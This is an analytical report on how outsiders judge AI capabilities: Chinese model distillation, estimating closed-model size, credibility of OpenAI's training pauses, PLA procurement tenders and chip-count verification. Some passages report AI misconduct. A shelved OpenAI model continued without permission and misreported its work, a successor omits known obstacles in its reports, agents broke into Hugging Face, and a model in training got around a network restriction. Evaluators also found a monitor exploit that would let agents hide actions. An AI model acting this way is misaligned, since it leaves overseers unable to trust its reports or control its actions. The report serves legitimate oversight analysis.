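The cyber results are mixed evidence that Chinese models were distilled from American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits. A model trained on another's answers would plausibly do worse on tasks that the public versions of American models refuse to perform. But a laboratory that copied nothing might fail at the same tasks because it had fewer chips. GLM-5.3's results are harder to explain by copying alone, because it roughly matched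 Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Z.ai may have learned from weaker public models and then improved on them, which would be partly its own achievement.

How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for. A bank that has to defend itself against GLM-5.3 need not care where the model's skill came from. An official who wants to know how Chinese laboratories would fare without access to American models should expect them to do somewhat worse than their test scores suggest. Blocking the copying and watching the next few releases would be a better test than any count of tokens, although new chip restrictions in the same period would make the result harder to interpret. Uren (2026) doubts, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, that the government's plan will worry the Chinese laboratories much.

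### If the weights stop coming

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 instead of using Z.ai's own service. If Z.ai had offered the model only through that service, CAISI would have had to send its private test questions to Z.ai's computers, where they might not have stayed private. Z.ai could also have closed the testers' accounts, or given them a weaker or stronger model than other customers. American developers switched off some safeguards so that CAISI could measure their models' full abilities, but a Chinese company would have little reason to do the same for the American government.

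If a developer also keeps its best model off the market, tests of its released models put only an upper limit on its lag. Suppose DeepSeek had published nothing after V4 Pro, and outsiders had no other Chinese model to test. In April 2026 they could have said that China was at most about eight months behind. A year later that limit would have risen to 20 months, because GPT-5 would be 20 months old. The true lag might still be eight months, or DeepSeek might have caught up.

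Developers briefly held back weights in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI planned a delay of up to 11 days for Kimi K3. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then released the weights under a permissive licence. The House committees describe two developments that could last longer: new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The licences would not stop a government laboratory from testing a downloaded copy, but a ban on overseas access would, at least for new models. Outsiders could not tell from the ban alone whether Beijing was hiding a lead or protecting its companies' business.

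## What outsiders can tell about closed and unreleased models

The leading American laboratories keep their best models' weights secret. Competitors and foreign governments can pay to use most of these models, directly or through intermediaries, and measure how well and how fast they answer. But the laboratories do not sell access to some of their strongest models, and outsiders depend mostly on the information the laboratories choose to release about those.

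Even a paying tester can't be sure which model is answering. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that one comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks because a substitute model had taken over. Testers of a closed model can't check the paid service against a downloaded original, as they can with an open-weight model.

### How speed limits size

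Laboratories rarely disclose how many parameters a closed model has, but outsiders can use its speed to estimate an upper limit. A language model normally writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the last, and for each token the chips must read every active parameter from memory.

Chips take far longer to read a model's parameters from memory than to do the arithmetic for one token. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 H100 chips, where the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and the reading takes 27 milliseconds.

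An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Introl's *Cost Per Token Analysis*, so eight can read 26.8. If they produce 200 tokens a second for one user, then:

**26.8 terabytes per second ÷ 200 tokens per second = 134 gigabytes per token**

If each parameter takes up one byte, the model can use at most 134 billion parameters per token. The true number must be somewhat lower because the chips also have to read stored data about the conversation and exchange results with each other.

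The limit applies only to active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek's V3 can be many times larger in total.

Several serving techniques raise the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all while reading its parameters only once. The company can also store each parameter in 4 bits, or spread the model over more chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips. The table shows how each technique changes the limit at 200 tokens a second.

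| Setup | Most data per reading | Most active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, 8-bit parameters | 134 GB | 134 billion |
| Eight H100s, 4-bit parameters | 134 GB | 268 billion |
| Eight H100s, 8-bit, three tokens per reading | 402 GB | 402 billion |
| 72-chip rack, 8-bit parameters | 2,880 GB | 2.9 trillion |

With all three changes, the limit would be about 17 trillion, too high to be useful. The calculation therefore helps only an observer who knows roughly what hardware and methods the company uses.

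Slow answers don't show that a model is large. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) points out that a provider may run a model slowly because this is cheaper. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI sells an "Ultrafast" mode that runs the same models up to 4.5 times faster.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated from the speed and price of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the model had about 200 billion parameters, an eighth as many as GPT-4. It warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

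### Prices, delays and obscure facts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looked at large models whose sizes are public and found that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have different prices. Prices also depend on the provider's costs and on what competitors charge. This casts doubt on Premoli, Foa and Bertolotti's claim that outsiders can reliably work out a closed model's parameter count from its price.

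A price change can still be a clue. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and SemiAnalysis describes it as OpenAI's first increase in pre-training scale since GPT-4.5. In November 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its top model by 20% when it replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model may be cheaper to run, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had also been undercutting the old one.

OpenAI doubles its price per input token when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price stays the same. Epoch AI sent both companies' models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and timed the delay before the first word of the answer. By its fitted curves, 10,000 extra tokens added 0.14 seconds to GPT-5.6 Sol's delay for a 100,000-token prompt and 0.32 seconds for a million-token prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Like the price difference, this suggests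 that GPT relies more on comparing every token with all the earlier ones, which takes computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length. The results for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

Another method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can't deduce when a little-known museum opened, so to answer correctly it must have stored the date, and storage takes parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 questions to open models of known size, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

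The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence then found that Li's code replaced negative scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models more, because they guess wrongly more often. The line relating score to size became less steep, so a slightly higher score implied a much larger model. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though Benjamin and Lawrence do not trust that number either. Li has since changed the scoring and now gives ranges from about a third of each estimate to three times it.

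*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) similarly uses memorised passages to set lower bounds on a model's size. Speed gives an upper limit and memorisation a lower one, but the two can't be combined into a range for a mixture-of-experts model, because the upper limit applies to active parameters and the lower limit to total parameters.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

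Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested an early version in March. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that the tasks the model could complete half the time were ones that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May and warned that its tests cannot reliably measure performance on longer tasks. The result therefore gave rivals a rough lower limit on Anthropic's capabilities two months earlier, but no upper limit.

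Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. The higher price could reflect a larger model, a shortage of chips, or a lack of competitors for that product. The model's exploit results come from Anthropic's own tests. A flaw the model found in someone else's software would be better evidence because the maintainers could confirm it, though they could not tell how much human help the model had.

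On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that it attributed to an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, the theorem is true regardless of who or what wrote the proof. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

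The proofs indicate what OpenAI can produce, but outsiders have only its word that one unreleased model wrote them. Outsiders also can't tell how often the model failed. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems, 722 successes would be a 72% success rate, but if it tried 100,000, the rate would be 0.7%. To predict how the model would do on a new problem, a foreign government would need to know the number of attempts, how much computing power the model used and how much people helped.

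Outsiders know even less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. In tests, the model sometimes continued without permission and did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

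Outsiders could see that OpenAI did not release the model in October, but they could not check why. A safety problem, disappointing performance or high running costs would each explain the decision. Jain also mentioned a trade-off with "laziness", the model's tendency to give up on hard tasks, so safety and performance may both have played a part.

OpenAI's released models offer some clues about the shelved Astra. OpenAI sold a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and Epoch AI found that its delay rose much less steeply with prompt length than GPT-6 Sol's did. Astra may have shared whatever change caused this.

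GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the Journal's report. In its published safety assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of GPT-6.1 Astra's weak points, so OpenAI may not have fully solved the problem. Outsiders can't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, because they never had access to the earlier model.

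The assessment also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first *externally released* model to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

### Announcements that cost something

A company that announces a pause in training is sending a signal, and a rival has to decide how far to believe it. The political scientist James Fearon analysed two ways a signal can be costly. The sender incurs a sunk cost at the start, whatever happens later. A sender that ties its hands loses something, such as its reputation, only if it breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a government mobilising troops in a crisis. This costs money and also puts the country in a better position to fight.

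CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions* and added two more types of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, while the sender incurs reducible costs at once but can later recover part of them. The study's examples of installment costs include Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar one.

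OpenAI's pauses could involve several of these costs. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on models intended for release. The lost training time was a sunk cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, which is an installment cost. OpenAI also tied its hands by saying that its largest planned run would wait for more evidence of alignment, but only loosely, because OpenAI alone would decide when it had enough.

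The losses from pausing training make a company's announcement of a pause more believable only if a company that was lying would suffer them too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. A pause is easy to fake, because a company that kept training would avoid the main loss and outsiders might not notice.

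### What a rival would see of a pause

| Evidence | If the pause is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from data centres | Little change if other work fills the chips, otherwise a drop | No change |
| Spending on compute | Little change, because idle chips still cost money | No change |
| New models | Finished models still appear, later ones may slip | Models appear on a schedule that outsiders don't know |
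| Employees | Some may confirm it | Some may leak that training continued |
| Assessors with access to training records | They could confirm it | They could expose it |

The August pause would have been especially hard to see, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra. Public spending figures are also too coarse to reveal such a pause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if a company of that size could stop paying for a tenth of its chips while they sat idle for two weeks, its quarterly bill would fall by only about 1.5%.

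A gap in releases is also weak evidence of a training pause. If a laboratory releases a major model about every ten weeks, an observer has an 80% chance of seeing none in any given two weeks. Even if a pause ruled out releases, seeing none would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and would raise the observer's estimate that the laboratory had paused from 50% to 56%. But a training pause does not stop a company from releasing a finished model. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the August pause.

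The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluations and tool-using work with OpenAI's most capable models. It followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. A satellite might have detected a drop in heat at a building used only for the paused work, but an observer would have needed to know which building to watch.

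Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that training had been paused for a month, and would have underestimated how much training OpenAI had done.

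### Outside checks on the pauses

One part of OpenAI's account has outside support. The company said it used the September pause to have agents attack its own defences, and the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is good evidence that OpenAI did serious security testing, but the company could have done the same testing without stopping any training.

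METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had researchers inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, but not whether training later stopped. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it cut.

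On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they may receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If OpenAI handed over a complete, dated series of checkpoints, the assessors could tell when a training run stopped. But the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not pauses in training. Mowshowitz also argues that the assessors are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

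Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A foreign government might still discount findings from assessors chosen by OpenAI.

No outsider appears to have publicly confirmed either pause, though both were probably real. Many employees would have known if training had continued, and lying would have gained OpenAI only a week or two. Patell and Guest point out that a government might sacrifice its reputation if it expected overwhelming power in return. For the same reason, a long pause, or one just before a major breakthrough, would be much harder to believe without inspection.

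### Whether the announcements are advertising

A laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful. R&D World notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in AI development at a time when its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to about $47 billion in five months. The timing doesn't show that warnings increase sales, and the article mainly credits demand from businesses and Anthropic's coding product. OpenAI's explanation of the August slowdown, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, also started with its models' growing capability. About two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*.

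Publicity about safety may also influence regulation, because a company that visibly restrains itself gives officials a reason to rely on voluntary measures instead of passing laws. Laboratories and the Trump administration have promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down.

These motives make announcements less informative, but they affect some claims more than others. Saying that a model is too powerful to release makes it sound impressive, so a rival should give that claim little weight without a test. Admitting that a model misreports its own work can put off customers, especially the businesses that OpenAI wants to hand long tasks to its agents, so OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra deserves more weight than a boast would. Even so, the company may have found it less embarrassing to admit that the model was unsafe than that it was disappointing.

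## Reading China's military AI plans from tenders, patents and datasets

Outsiders can test many of China's civilian AI models, but its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), does not release its systems. It does publish tenders for many of its smaller purchases to attract bids from companies. Researchers read these alongside patents, stray datasets and company advertising, and can learn a fair amount about the systems the PLA wants but much less about its existing capabilities.

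### Nine thousand requests

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. In a request for proposals, a military unit describes something it needs and invites suppliers to bid.

The CSET researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents for AI-related Chinese keywords. They also used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each document was AI-related and to translate the documents into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

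Their definition of "AI-related" includes autonomous vehicles, specialised chips and any collection, processing or labelling of data. It is so broad that the 9,000 requests probably include some purchases that few people would call AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the method in more detail for a companion study of contracts. The keywords for contract titles include "server", "experiment" and "data". If the keywords and the model disagreed about a document, a person decided.

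The requests that Probasco and colleagues analysed most closely concern three military tasks:

- **Decision support.** Some units wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
- **Sensing.** Many requests concerned the sea. Units wanted AI to recognise underwater objects from sonar, and to predict water temperature, which affects how sonar works. Others wanted algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits.
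- **Data fusion**, which means combining readings from several sensors. The most ambitious requests were for systems that would combine drone cameras, thermal imagers and satellites, including foreign-owned ones, to follow several moving objects at once.

Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by task, because many are vague or cover several tasks, so readers can't check how strong the reported emphasis on the sea is. Most budgets were small, deadlines were often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The researchers reasonably infer from this that the PLA was experimenting. They could not tell whether any supplier delivered something that worked.

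### From one request to a conclusion

In one request, the PLA wanted to use AI to stress-test encryption methods and measure their performance. The text mentions "MISTY" and "Feistel".

Many ciphers, outdated and current, use the Feistel design, though the current American standard, AES, does not. Probasco and colleagues think MISTY is probably MISTY1, a cipher the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. They infer from the interest in an old cipher that the PLA may want to read not only current messages but "perhaps also historical collections", meaning encrypted material stored years ago.

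Probasco and colleagues are probably right about MISTY1, but their conclusion about stored messages is much weaker. Cryptographers have studied MISTY1 publicly since the 1990s, so a laboratory might also choose it just as a familiar cipher for testing its tool. China's SM4 cipher has a Feistel-type design, which gives a unit protecting Chinese networks a reason to mention Feistel. Probasco and colleagues accept that the tool could be defensive.

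Suppose a codebreaking unit would be twice as likely as a defensive one to name MISTY1. An analyst who initially saw a 20% chance that the buyer wanted to break old messages should then raise that estimate to only 33%.

### What the PLA bought

Award notices are stronger evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, naming 1,560 winners. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is a small fraction of China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year.

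Some of the purchases match the requests. iFlytek Digital, a speech technology company, won contracts for a speech processing and translation system and a decision-support system. A research institute in Nanjing won $5.1 million to build a system for combining large amounts of data. Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop an "intelligent decision control system" that combines people and machines.

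The 2,857 awards and 9,000 requests don't show what share of requests led to a purchase. The awards for January to April 2023 are incomplete, and the PLA doesn't publish every award. The requests include both early notices of intent and formal tenders, so one purchase may appear twice.

The number of awards published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give 16%. They interpret the rise as a significant expansion of AI buying, but the PLA may also have published a larger share of its awards.

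### Training a model on pictures of destroyers

In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a Chinese dataset on Roboflow, a public website for sharing training images. It was called *Zhousidun* ("Zeus's Shield"), the Chinese name for the Aegis combat system on American destroyers. Its 608 photographs and satellite images mainly showed American destroyers, with some Japanese, South Korean and other allied ships. Boxes drawn on the images marked the ships' radars and missile launchers, whereas academic datasets usually mark only the whole ship.

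In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained YOLOv8, a standard object-detection model, on 557 of the images and tested it on the other 51. They then built a computer model of a destroyer at sea and tested the detector on views of it from different angles. The overall score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects without false alarms.

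| Test images | Overall score | Parts found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 images from the dataset | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic destroyer, all angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Synthetic destroyer, oblique angles | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Synthetic destroyer, from above | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

If a satellite image showed 100 radars and launchers, the model would find about 18 and raise one or two false alarms. The 0.926 score somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the test images came from the same web collection as the training images and the researchers reported the best score the model reached during training. The synthetic results may understate its performance, since a model trained on photographs can struggle with computer-generated images whatever the viewing angle.

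Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field a model this poor, but they say somebody could turn it into a powerful detector by adding a few real drone images.

The experiment shows what a person with public photos and free software can do. The PLA could do at least as well, and probably better, because it can photograph American ships itself. But the experiment doesn't show that the PLA has built or fielded such a detector. The only clue to the dataset's origin is an account name that points to ShanghaiTech University, and Gupta and colleagues accept that its creator could have been a navy scientist or an undergraduate. They go too far when they call their analysis a "potentially useful predictor" of China's machine-learning arsenal.

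There is better evidence that the PLA is practising attacks on these ships. The Maritime Executive's *China's Newest Target-Practice "Ship" Looks Exactly Like a U.S. Destroyer* describes increasingly detailed mock-ups of American warships at a military target range in Xinjiang. The mock-ups are clearly the PLA's own, but they provide no information about its AI.

### Patents and advertisements

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, draws on patent applications, military research papers, procurement records and contractors' claims. In December 2024, a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on training a language model with intercepted signals, satellite data, reports from human sources and other intelligence. The institute claimed the model would support every stage of intelligence work. The application shows that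 someone at the institute had the idea, but not that it had the data or built the model.

Military researchers are often more candid in their papers. In June 2024, researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and other institutions described adapting Meta's Llama 13B model to analyse open sources. They also warned that current language models invent too much to be used directly in this work. That warning deserves more weight than the patent claim because it made their own project look less useful.

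Recorded Future judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied one. It did not check the technical claims it collected, and it warns that sellers tend to exaggerate. Tenders provide some separate support, since Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy DeepSeek's models, though not necessarily for intelligence work.

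Sellers' claims are hard to check, as a dispute in spring 2026 shows. During the war in Iran, two Hangzhou companies, MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, advertised that they had used AI to track American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that American officials and experts disagreed about whether the tools posed a real threat.

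MizarVision's claim to have located aircraft at bases in the Middle East is plausible. The company published images with counts of the aircraft, and anyone with satellite pictures from the same days could check the counts. Such a check could confirm the numbers but not how much of the work the AI did. Jing'an released what it said was a recording of two American stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. American officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese companies could intercept such communications, and without the recording outsiders have little to examine.

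MizarVision also claimed to have tracked the American build-up before the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". Some analysts replied that the companies' abilities may be overstated, since the operation had surprised Beijing. But MizarVision could have seen the build-up without knowing its purpose, or officials could have ignored its warnings. Reports dated before the operation would be better evidence of the company's abilities than Beijing's surprise.

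One American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that even if the capability "isn't there yet", the main concern is the intent. The advertising shows that the companies want customers who are interested in American forces, but it is weaker evidence of what the Chinese government intends. MizarVision holds a certificate that allows it to supply the PLA, but it does not disclose its customers.

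### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these sources by how much they reveal about what the PLA can use today, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Use, at least once | Whether the system would work against an enemy |
| Contract award | A purchase | Whether the supplier delivered a working product |
| Tender | A need and a budget | Whether anyone could meet the need |
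| Patent application | An idea | Whether anyone built it |
| Advertisement | What the seller wants buyers to believe | Whether it is true |

Even footage of a military exercise can mislead analysts. In January 2026 a PLA institution tested a drone swarm, and state television showed one soldier supervising some 200 drones, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The PLA chose to have the test filmed, so the broadcast also reflects what it wanted viewers to see. Companies fly thousands of drones along programmed routes in light shows, so the number alone is not impressive. Evidence that the drones had reacted to something unexpected would be more telling.

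Tenders become the best source if the question is what the PLA *wants*, because the buyer has to explain its needs clearly enough for a stranger to meet them. An analyst who could follow one system from tender to award to exercise would have a much stronger case than any of the three sources provides alone. No such chain of evidence connects the request to control 80 aircraft with the 200 drones shown on television.

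### Does a wish list show strength, weakness or intention?

Probasco and colleagues argue that the tenders show Beijing "backing up its words with concrete steps". The tenders do show effort, but a request for a submarine detector does not show that the military has obtained one. The number of requests is also poor evidence of strength, because a military that fails to get what it wants may have to ask again.

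A PLA request for a technology may mean that the PLA lacks it, but the request alone does not prove a gap, because armed forces also replace and extend equipment they already have. The requests for undersea sensing and decision support fit the idea of a gap, since American submarines are hard for China to find and the PLA has long worried about its officers' judgement. But the PLA also asked for facial recognition, in which China is a leader. The case for weakness is stronger when Chinese experts describe the same gap elsewhere. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Military Times that Chinese academics write frankly that China cannot close the overall gap with the United States in military AI for now.

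The PLA's intentions are hard to infer from its tenders. Probasco and colleagues see an emphasis on countering American advantages at sea and in space. But almost any navy near American submarines would want to detect them, whether it planned to attack Taiwan or feared being attacked. The American navy has advertised for data-fusion software too. Probasco and colleagues also assumed that every maritime request had a military or security purpose because it came from the PLA, even though ocean data helps with weather forecasts and safe navigation. That assumption is sensible for sorting documents, but it isn't evidence of what the PLA intends.

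Some requests are more informative because they specify where the PLA means to use the equipment. One buyer wanted portable systems to use in Tibet for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Another wanted a searchable "fake sample library" in at least ten languages, with tools for swapping faces in videos. A unit that only wanted to *detect* fakes might also need a library of examples, but it would have less use for portable equipment in a particular region. The Tibet request is therefore fairly good evidence that the buyer intended to use deepfakes, though it doesn't show how often or against whom.

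The public tenders also leave out whatever the PLA considers too secret to advertise. The absence of a request for AI in nuclear command, for example, would not show that the PLA had no interest in it. The tenders are good evidence of what the PLA is interested in, weaker evidence of its shortcomings, and very weak evidence of its strength or war plans.

### How China closed its databases

Foreign researchers have found this work harder since China began restricting access to its databases. In September 2022, China's internet regulator began requiring reviews of major data exports. The main changes followed in 2023 and included limits on foreign access to a journal portal and corporate registry databases (The China Project, *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, 2023; Times Higher Education, *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages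 knowledge’*, 2023; Bloomberg, *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases*, 2023).

| Database | What it holds | What changed for users abroad |
|---|---|---|
| CNKI | Over 90% of China's scholarly publications | Lost theses, conference papers, yearbooks and census data from 1 April 2023 |
| Qichacha | Company records | Need a Chinese phone number |
| Tianyancha | Company records | Need an internet address in mainland China |
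| Wind | Financial and company data | Lost the company registry |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had also restricted access to databases of patents and procurement documents, according to investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023).

The Wall Street Journal reported that American research was partly responsible for China's limits on access to its data. According to Bloomberg's *China limits data after US research spurred alarm, WSJ says*, one report that caught Beijing's attention was CSET's *Silicon Twist*, which used thousands of purchasing records to study the Chinese military's access to American AI chips. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* confirms that the centre was notified in March 2023 of changes to its CNKI access. A CSET spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the centre did not know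 what might have triggered the restrictions.

The many articles about this link all rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, so they count as one report. The link is plausible, but Chinese officials had worried for years about foreigners' use of open sources. A 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets agency, cited in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026), warned that foreign analysts could mine open sources and that big data blurred the line between secret and non-secret information. The American reports may have hastened restrictions that Beijing would eventually have introduced anyway.

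Brussee tried to reach all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, but only about 10% of the total explicitly blocked foreign visitors. Most of the other failures came from poor network connections, so an observer who treated every failure as deliberate would overstate the blocking about fivefold. MERICS, a German research institute, also distinguishes this blocking from a general decline in what the government publishes, which affects Chinese citizens as much as foreigners.

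Some analysts adapted by using virtual private networks, which can make a foreign computer appear to be in China, and others could buy restricted data from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. Neither method replaced visits and interviews, which were also becoming harder. A revised espionage law added legal risk because it was vague enough to cover even public information.

The restrictions did not stop the procurement research. CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 awards from 2023 and 2024 and describes an earlier study of nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020. The two studies used different methods, so their totals do not show how much the PLA's buying grew. The requests for proposals are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues leave out references to individual documents because they are sensitive. Anyone who wants to check their reading of the encryption request has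 to ask them for the source.

Tessa Baker of CSET told The China Project that losing data could lead to "exaggerated perceptions" of China's abilities, based on hearsay and anecdotes. CSET has an interest in keeping the databases open, but the missile gap supports her warning, because it shrank once satellites supplied more photographs.

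## Finding a hidden AI project, with or without a treaty

The PLA publishes tenders because it wants companies to bid. A government breaking a promise to limit its AI work would publish nothing, so its rivals would have to find the project another way. No agreement to limit AI work exists, but several groups have worked out how states could enforce one. Others expect states to watch each other's laboratories without any agreement, and to sabotage a project that frightens them enough.

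### How Plan A would trace the world's chips

One of the most detailed proposals is *Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. In it, the United States proposes a deal to China in 2029, and China accepts. Both sides stop training new models for about a year while they count each other's chips and build better ways to check on each other. Research then resumes in the open and at a controlled speed. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, arrives around 2040 instead of in the early 2030s. The project recommends this course, but its members put the chance that it happens at 3% to 15%.

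The count starts with sales records. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted summary by a Japanese consultancy, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their purchases first, along with their suppliers. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100e. Analysts can then compare what the buyers and sellers report. If a chipmaker reports selling 50,000 chips but its customers report buying 49,000, the missing 1,000 need an explanation.

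In the scenario, these records leave about 1% of compute untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer lists and owners had retired old chips. Satellite images lead inspectors to half of that. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and immunity from prosecution to anyone who comes forward. These percentages come from the scenario, and no state has tried such a count.

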